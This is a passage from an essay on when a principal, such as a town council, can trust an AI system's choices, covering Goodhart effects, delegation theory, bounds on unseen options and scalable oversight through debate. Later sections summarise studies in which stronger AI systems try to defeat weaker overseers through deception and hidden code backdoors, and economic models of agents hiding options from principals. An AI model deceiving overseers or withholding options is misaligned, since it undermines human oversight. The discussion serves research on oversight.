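With normal errors, the opportunity cost shrinks from about 0.05 to 0.03 as the search widens, contrary to the claim that a wider search increases it. With exponential errors, the pick stops improving, because once an estimate exceeds 1, higher estimates give no more information about the option. The principal would do better with its own ten ideas. With power-law errors, widening the search makes the pick worse, until it is barely better than an option chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the true value here rises at first and then falls back to the average.

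All three systems have the same correlation with the principal's values. A correlation measured across ordinary options is therefore a poor predictor of how good the top pick will be, because it is barely affected by the few options the system overrates most.

When values have no ceiling, the result depends on whether very good options or very large errors are more common. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that an extremely high estimate means either the option is extremely good or the error is extremely large, and that with heavy tails it is usually one or the other rather than some of each. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a heavy tail, is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, stricter selection eventually yields options no better than average. If the error's tail is light enough and values have no upper limit, stricter selection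 yields options whose value grows without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the stages in between, in which optimising goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

A sensible system could avoid some of this. In the power-law case with a million options, the winning estimate is usually above 20, on a scale that stops at 1. A system programmed with the scale's limit would reject that estimate. *Embedded Agency* says more generally that a system can correct for regressional Goodhart by applying Bayes' rule, although the calculation is often too demanding. The correction also requires a model of how the system's own errors behave. The bus system treats its reading of the town as accurate, so it makes no correction.

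The weakest assumption in these models is that errors are independent of an option's true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that elaborate plans probably have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate, so good options and large errors may occur together. A critical commenter on the post argues that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. For instance, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of mannequins.

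*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of values. If the two are jointly normal and values vary more than errors, stronger selection still improves the chosen option without limit, whatever their correlation. But the paper also includes a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest for the worst options. In that case, stronger selection by the estimate drives the chosen option's true value down to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

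There is little evidence about which case real systems fall into. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous test on random text. This is mildly reassuring, but the larger model had only seven billion parameters, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

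El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case in which the option that scores highest on a measure falls far below the best available. An algorithm recommends content for 100 rounds to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure of user satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, so the normal model would predict that the version ranked highest by the measure gets about four fifths of the way from average to best. That version's true satisfaction score was 986, while the best version's was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as proof that real systems behave the same way, but the measure's only error, underestimating how easily the user's likes change, is an ordinary one.

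### Delegating every problem and delegating some

A principal who can't see the system's errors still has to decide what to delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this decision in terms of three properties of an agent. Accuracy is how well its beliefs fit the facts, alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's, and reach is the range of actions and problems open to it.

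One example shows how misalignment can outweigh better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening the box gives her 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he shared Alice's aims, delegating to him would give her 2.33 on average. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. He therefore opens some boxes that she would want left shut and leaves shut some that she would want opened, which reduces her average to 1.92. His better information raises her average by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

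Suppose Alice wants to delegate to Bob every decision she might ever face. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this is safe only if Bob shares every strict preference between actions that she would have after learning what he believes and wants. If they would rank even one pair of actions differently, she might face a choice between exactly those two, and she would expect to lose by delegating it. A system could agree with the town about every plan except A and B and still fail this condition. The theorem does not establish how large the loss would be or how often such a choice would come up.

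Delegating only a limited class of problems demands much less. In another example, the principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and will face a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The agent shares her aims and will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if its estimate is 60 per cent and impossible if its estimate is 40. She should delegate for every value of x. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects the agent to take the bet exactly when it is going to rain, and for any other x the agent does what she would have done alone.

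At x = 0.9 the agent turns the bet down even when it forecasts 60 per cent, though she would then want to accept. She loses nothing compared with deciding alone, because she would have refused too. Compared with the best choice that the agent's forecast made possible, she loses 0.1 whenever it rains. This disagreement is over facts, but the same holds for values. A system that undervalues evening buses can safely choose between plans that all stop at seven, because the plans don't differ in evening service.

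The principal can also limit the system's discretion. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who delegates treatment decisions to an AI system that may not share her aims. She can restrict how many people it treats and how much information it receives. As she accepts more downside risk, she first delegates cases with more uncertain outcomes, then those with more certain ones.

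### What reach adds

Herrmann and colleagues treat reach as a change in the problems that arise. Alice can reach three boxes and Bob five. They have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box if its average content is at least zero.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Opened? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.0 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
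| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | Yes | Bob |

Each of them faces one of their boxes at random. Herrmann and colleagues score each person by adding up the losses from opened boxes and the winnings missed in unopened ones, then subtracting the winnings collected. Lower scores are better, and Alice scores −0.11 to Bob's −1.57. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, even if he charges a fee, as long as the fee is smaller than his advantage.

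In the sampling model, a system picks the best of everything it can reach, so extra options can never hurt it if it ranks them correctly. In the box model, five more boxes that Bob rightly refused to open would halve his average winnings, because he would face them half the time. The box model suits an agent that has to deal with whatever comes up, such as a system that answers a town's letters, while the sampling model suits one that designs a single bus network.

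The score compares Bob with Alice's own performance, but it also penalizes each of them for winnings they missed. Suppose a value error makes Bob leave box 5 shut. Alice would still average 0.90 by delegating, against 0.67 on her own. Yet Bob's score rises to 0.43, which is worse than hers, so by this rule she should keep the decision and accept lower winnings. Because the rule mixes the two baselines, average winnings seem a better guide for deciding whether to delegate. The winnings Bob missed are a reason to look for a better delegate.

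Herrmann and colleagues point out that reach can also bring in options much worse than any the principal had, and they include sophisticated manipulation among the examples of what an AI system might add. With enough reach, even an agent that tried to minimise Alice's winnings could be worth hiring, if its worst box were better than her best. Alice can work this out because she has a list of the boxes and their contents.

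## What a principal can find out about options it cannot imagine

Unlike Alice with her boxes, the council has no list of bus plans. But it can still learn something about the plans it has missed, because some facts about a problem hold for every solution, including those nobody has thought of.

### Limits that cover every option

A delivery van visits 100 shops in a loop, and the best route its owner has found is 1,020 km long. There are more than 10¹⁵⁵ possible routes, so nobody can check them all. The owner can instead solve an easier version of the problem, which mathematicians call a relaxation. Every shop on a route has two legs, one arriving and one leaving, and together these can't be shorter than the distances to its two nearest neighbours. So the owner drops the requirement that the legs join up into a loop and gives every shop its two shortest legs. If these average 9 km and 11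 km, the total is

100 × (9 + 11) / 2 = 1,000 km,

divided by two because each leg belongs to two shops. Every real route must be at least this long. An unseen route can therefore save at most 20 km out of 1,020, or just under 2 per cent.

This simple relaxation usually gives a limit well below the length of the best route, so routing software uses tighter ones. If a route is much longer than the limit, the owner can't tell whether the route is poor or the limit is loose. The same problem arises with AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 touching balls. The proven limit is 868, so an unseen arrangement could have up to 46 per cent more balls, or 593 may already be the maximum.

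Proofs of this kind require a mathematical description of what counts as an option and how good each one is. Such a description is usually possible for routing, timetabling, loading containers and assigning staff to shifts. Physics sets limits for some engineering problems. A heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600 = 50 per cent of the heat it takes in into work, however ingenious the design. Nobody can prove anything similar about a wedding speech or a pension reform, because nobody can describe all the options and their value mathematically.

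A proof can also mislead a principal who forgets what it covers. Suppose an analyst proves that no network using the town's own buses can bring the average journey below 25 minutes. Plan A achieves 26, so it looks almost perfect, yet the town is forgoing 25 points because the proof doesn't cover evening service or any plan that borrows vehicles. The analyst could extend the proof to plans that borrow vehicles by assuming unlimited vehicles, but the limit might then drop to 14 minutes, and the council would learn very little from it. Relaxing more restrictions extends the proof to more unimagined plans but weakens the limit.

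For many of these problems, software can also calculate how much the best result would improve if one restriction were slightly looser, which economists call a shadow price. If an extra evening vehicle would help the town far more than an extra stop or a wider road, the council would know to look for vehicles before anybody had mentioned pooling, but only if the software's objective included evening travel.

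### Failed searches as evidence

A principal who can't prove that no better option exists can still point out that people have looked hard for one and found nothing. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) asks when this is good evidence. It focuses on scientific theories that experiments can't yet test, such as string theory, which some physicists trust partly because nobody has found a rival.

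Let T be the claim that a theory fits all past and future observations, Y the number of rival theories that meet the same requirements and fit the existing data, and F the scientists' failure to find any. Dawid and colleagues assume that F bears on T only through Y. They also assume that a larger number of rivals never makes either F or T more likely, and that for some numbers it makes both less likely. Finally, they assume that the difficulty of the problem, which includes how clever and well equipped the searchers are, is independent of Y. It follows that

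P(T | F) > P(T).

The proof compares every pair of possible numbers of rivals. For a given difficulty, tᵢ is the chance that the theory is right if there are i rivals, and fᵢ is the chance that the search fails. Each pair with i < k contributes an amount proportional to (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ). Neither bracket can be negative, and both are positive for at least one pair, so the total is positive. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, provided they aren't certain of it.

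Some philosophers doubt that the argument achieves much. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of the things it describes. Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only if one starts with implausible beliefs about how many rival theories exist. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary beliefs are reasonable in a successful research field.

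The size of the effect matters more to the council than whether there is one, and that size depends on who does the searching. Suppose the council initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a much better plan exists, and it commissions a search that finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would find a much better plan if one existed | Chance that one exists, after the search fails |
|---|---|
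| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% |

Failure by a weak searcher tells the council almost nothing, because a weak searcher would probably have failed anyway.

Often the principal doesn't know how strong the searcher is. Suppose the council thinks the search is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of finding a much better plan if one exists. After the search fails, the chance that no such plan exists rises from 50 to 66 per cent, but the chance that the search was weak also rises, from 50 to 64 per cent. Dawid and colleagues make the same point about science, where a failed search for alternatives to a theory can be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for current researchers than it is for the theory. Hard problems may also have more or fewer solutions than easy ones. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the argument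 assumes the difficulty of a problem is independent of the number of solutions, and proves a more general version of the theorem to address this.

A principal can measure a searcher's strength by giving it problems with known answers. The council could give its system the old bus networks of twenty towns that later found much better ones, without revealing the new ones. If the system rediscovers the improvement in eighteen towns, its failure to improve on plan A is much stronger evidence that plan A is hard to beat than if it rediscovers only one. The test is valid only if the system did not learn about those towns in training.

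A principal can also estimate how many better options two searchers have both missed by comparing their lists. Ecologists use this method to count fish, marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one system finds 40 plans better than plan A, another finds 30, and 12 plans appear on both lists. The second system found 12 of the first system's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all better plans, there are 30/0.3 = 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different plans, so about 42 remain unseen. This assumes that the systems search independently. If they share training data and therefore blind spots, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The method also doesn't show how good the missed plans are.

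### The record of earlier searchers

Dawid and colleagues suggest that if theories in a research programme keep making correct predictions, there are probably few serious alternatives to them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* draws a much less comforting lesson from the history of science.

According to Mizrahi, Stanford argues that past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their successful theories, including some that the evidence of the time supported well and later scientists adopted. Stanford infers that present scientists probably fail in the same way, so we should not believe today's theories insofar as scientists reached them by eliminating the rivals they could think of. Physicists in 1800, for instance, could have eliminated every rival to Newton's theory of gravity that they knew and still have missed general relativity.

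An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is based on the fact that many successful theories turned out to be false. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) explains that Stanford's induction is about theorists rather than theories. Stanford's version is easier to apply to a council because it concerns how well people search for alternatives.

Chakravartty (2016) argues that someone who believes only selected parts of successful theories can probably avoid Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, since those parts may survive when a new theory arrives. Magnus (2010), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, is more sympathetic to Stanford. He thinks unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does, but he expects them to justify doubt only about some theories, not about most of science.

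Other critics say that past scientists had particular reasons for missing later theories. A physicist in 1800 lacked the geometry that general relativity uses, so his failure to think of the theory may not tell us much about physicists who have that geometry. In *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample suggests asking instead what we should expect of scientists in their role. The council can ask the same about its transport planners. It can reasonably expect them to have asked about idle vehicles, even if it can't expect them to have invented a new kind of engine.

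*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that Stanford's supporters have not defined which alternatives are relevant, and finds problems with three obvious definitions based on probability. A principal has less trouble defining them, because the relevant alternatives to plan A are the feasible plans that the town would rank above it.

The historical record is therefore mainly evidence about the left-hand column of the table above. If able people with strong incentives have often missed good alternatives, "we couldn't think of anything better" deserves little weight. The record is weaker evidence about an AI system that searches differently. It is also better evidence of how many alternatives exist than of what they are worth. Bridge engineers lost practically nothing by not knowing general relativity, although designers of satellite navigation needed it.

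### Asking an agent that knows of more options

The simplest way for the council to learn about plan B would be to ask the system that found it. Economists have studied when an agent who knows of more options than its principal chooses to mention them.

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) gives the example of a senior manager who lets a procurement officer choose what to buy. The officer will find out what each job needs and the manager won't, so she wants to leave him some choice. But his preference always differs from hers in the same direction, say toward slightly more expensive products. She therefore writes a list of permitted products, which can include only products she has heard of. Before she writes it, he decides which products to tell her about.

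If the principal knew every product, she would permit everything up to a certain price. The officer does better by hiding the products around that price and telling her about the more extreme ones. She then has to choose between a list that stops too low for demanding jobs and one that includes a product above her preferred limit. If he chooses carefully which products to hide, she permits the product above her limit.

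Suppose prices run from 0 to 1 and the officer's ideal purchase is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Her ideal is always 0.1 lower, and her loss is the square of the distance from it. If she knew about every product, she would cap the price at 0.8. But he hides the products priced between about 0.72 and 0.88, so she permits all prices up to 0.72 plus the product at 0.88. Her average loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0095, or by about 10 per cent. She is still right to use the officer despite his manipulation, because buying the same product every time would make her average loss at least 0.083.

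In this example, his trick works only if she doesn't know the product at 0.8. If she does, he gains nothing by hiding others and reveals everything. A principal who hears only about a cheap option and a lavish one should therefore look for something in between. In Auster and Pavoni's survey of about 1,400 Italian investors, less knowledgeable customers reported being offered fewer products, and the products seemed more extreme to them. This fits the model, although the data are self-reported and advisers may have had other reasons for what they offered.

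If the manager lists what she forbids instead of what she permits, the officer has no reason to tell her anything, because he can already buy whatever she hasn't heard of. She could also let him propose new products once he knows what a job needs. This helps her on average if the starting list stays the same, but the officer may reveal less at the start if he knows he can propose more later. In the numerical example, she benefits overall only if she already knows of a product within about 0.12 of her preferred limit.

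In Francetich and Schipper's procurement model, what suppliers disclose depends on which possible costs the buyer hasn't thought of. If she is unaware of the highest possible costs, suppliers who have those costs tell her about them, because otherwise she would offer them no contract worth accepting. But no supplier tells her about the lowest possible costs if she hasn't thought of them, because every supplier would look expensive by comparison. A road contractor would tell the council that the ground might be worse than it supposed, but not about a cheaper way to lay tarmac.

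Sellers have similar incentives. In Li and Schipper's *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), a seller can tell either all bidders or none that a feature exists, without revealing its actual value. The seller mentions the feature only if its expected value is positive. Bidders who remain unaware of a drawback pay more on average than they would if they knew it existed.

The silence in these models comes entirely from a conflict of interest. In the numerical example, the range of hidden prices is about 1.66 times the difference between the officer's ideal and the manager's, so the range shrinks to zero when they want the same thing. These models therefore give no reason to expect a system acting in good faith to hide plan B deliberately.

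But the manager can't permit a product she can't name, whatever the officer's motives. Even an honest officer would have to tell her about the product before he could buy it. A principal also learns little from silence about something it has never considered. If an advertisement for a house doesn't mention the roof, a buyer may suspect that the roof leaks. Francetich and Schipper cite earlier work showing that this inference fails when the buyer is unaware of the feature. The council has never considered pooling, so it can't wonder why a proposal doesn't mention it.

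A well-meaning system still leaves out whatever it scores low, so it tends to miss plans that it underrates because of its value error. A longer shortlist helps. Out of a million plans, the system that considers only journey times picks one worth 2.92 on average, while the best is worth 4.86. If it shows the council a shortlist of its top plans and the council judges them correctly, the council's choice is worth about 3.7 with five plans and about 4.4 with a hundred. The gain comes from differences in evening service among plans with similarly good journeys. If the top hundred are all minor variants of plan A, there is almost no gain, so the system should choose plans that differ substantially.

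The council could also ask how the plans differ instead of which are best. Li and Schipper distinguish making someone aware of a feature from giving them information about it. In their example, a buyer is told that a neighbour "may or may not" have a right of way across a property. This is true whatever the facts, so it contains no information, but it gets the buyer thinking about rights of way. Similarly, a system could report that workable plans differ in how late the buses run and who owns them, without knowing how much the town cares about evening buses. A councillor might then ask for the best plan with buses until midnight.

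### Help with judging

A principal who is shown an option still has to recognise that it is good. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano considers one kind of act-based agent, Arthur, who takes whichever action his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur can see better ones.

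Christiano recommends giving overseers extra time and help, but these can be hypothetical because Arthur only has to predict Hugh's rating. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to judge, and each agent can help to oversee a more capable successor.

Hugh might also approve the steps of Arthur's search instead of its result. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choices of which lines to explore. A system built from many small approved steps may then choose moves too subtle for Hugh to understand, which Christiano regards as an advantage. The eleventh-century householder could similarly approve a rule to try each device in a spare room and keep whichever cools it most, which would get him the air conditioner without his understanding the sketch.

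Christiano was cautiously optimistic that such agents could be about as useful as agents that pursue goals directly. But if Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, Arthur could not use all his intelligence to devise excellent plans. Christiano called this a serious problem but thought people could fix it by trial and error. Trial and error works only if somebody notices that the plans could have been better, and the council failed to notice this.

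Debate gives the overseer a second system that looks for faults in the first one's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The two systems argue in turn, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. A judge who could never check a thousand-step argument may still be able to check the one step the systems disagree on.

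In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about texts that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time with a debate and 60 per cent without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time with a debate and 48 per cent without. But these debaters had a text that the judges lacked, whereas a council and its planning system may have the same documents and differ in ability. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found mixed results when the debaters had no extra information.

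In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how a widening capability gap affects oversight. They had weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games and fitted curves to the results. At a gap of 400 Elo points in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. (In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9 per cent.) The rates fell further as the overseen systems became stronger.

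In these games the stronger system was trying to defeat its overseer. A planning system acting in good faith would try to explain its reasoning, so the council should do better than these figures suggest. But it can still argue persuasively for a mistake, and an overseer who can't follow the argument will have trouble noticing the mistake.

Debates of this kind also concern answers that somebody has already proposed. Two systems could argue about whether plan A cuts the average journey to 26 minutes without mentioning plan B. The council could instead reward the second system for producing a plan that the councillors prefer to the first system's. If both systems relied on the transport strategy, the second might begin with another way to shorten journeys. But after losing a few rounds, it would have a reason to try plans that differ in other respects, and the first plan with evening buses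 would probably win. The council's choice would also correct the value error, which its approval of plan A could not do.

A contest like this can help the council discover overlooked and uninventable options if one of the systems finds them, because the councillors can judge such plans once they see them. It can help with an unrecognisable option only if somebody can also show them why the option is good. A critic might reduce the dispute to a step that the principal can check, or the principal might run a trial. Teaching can also help, as it apparently did for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. The pension reform may have no decisive step to check and no quick trial to run, which would leave the council with only the systems' record on other questions to judge by.
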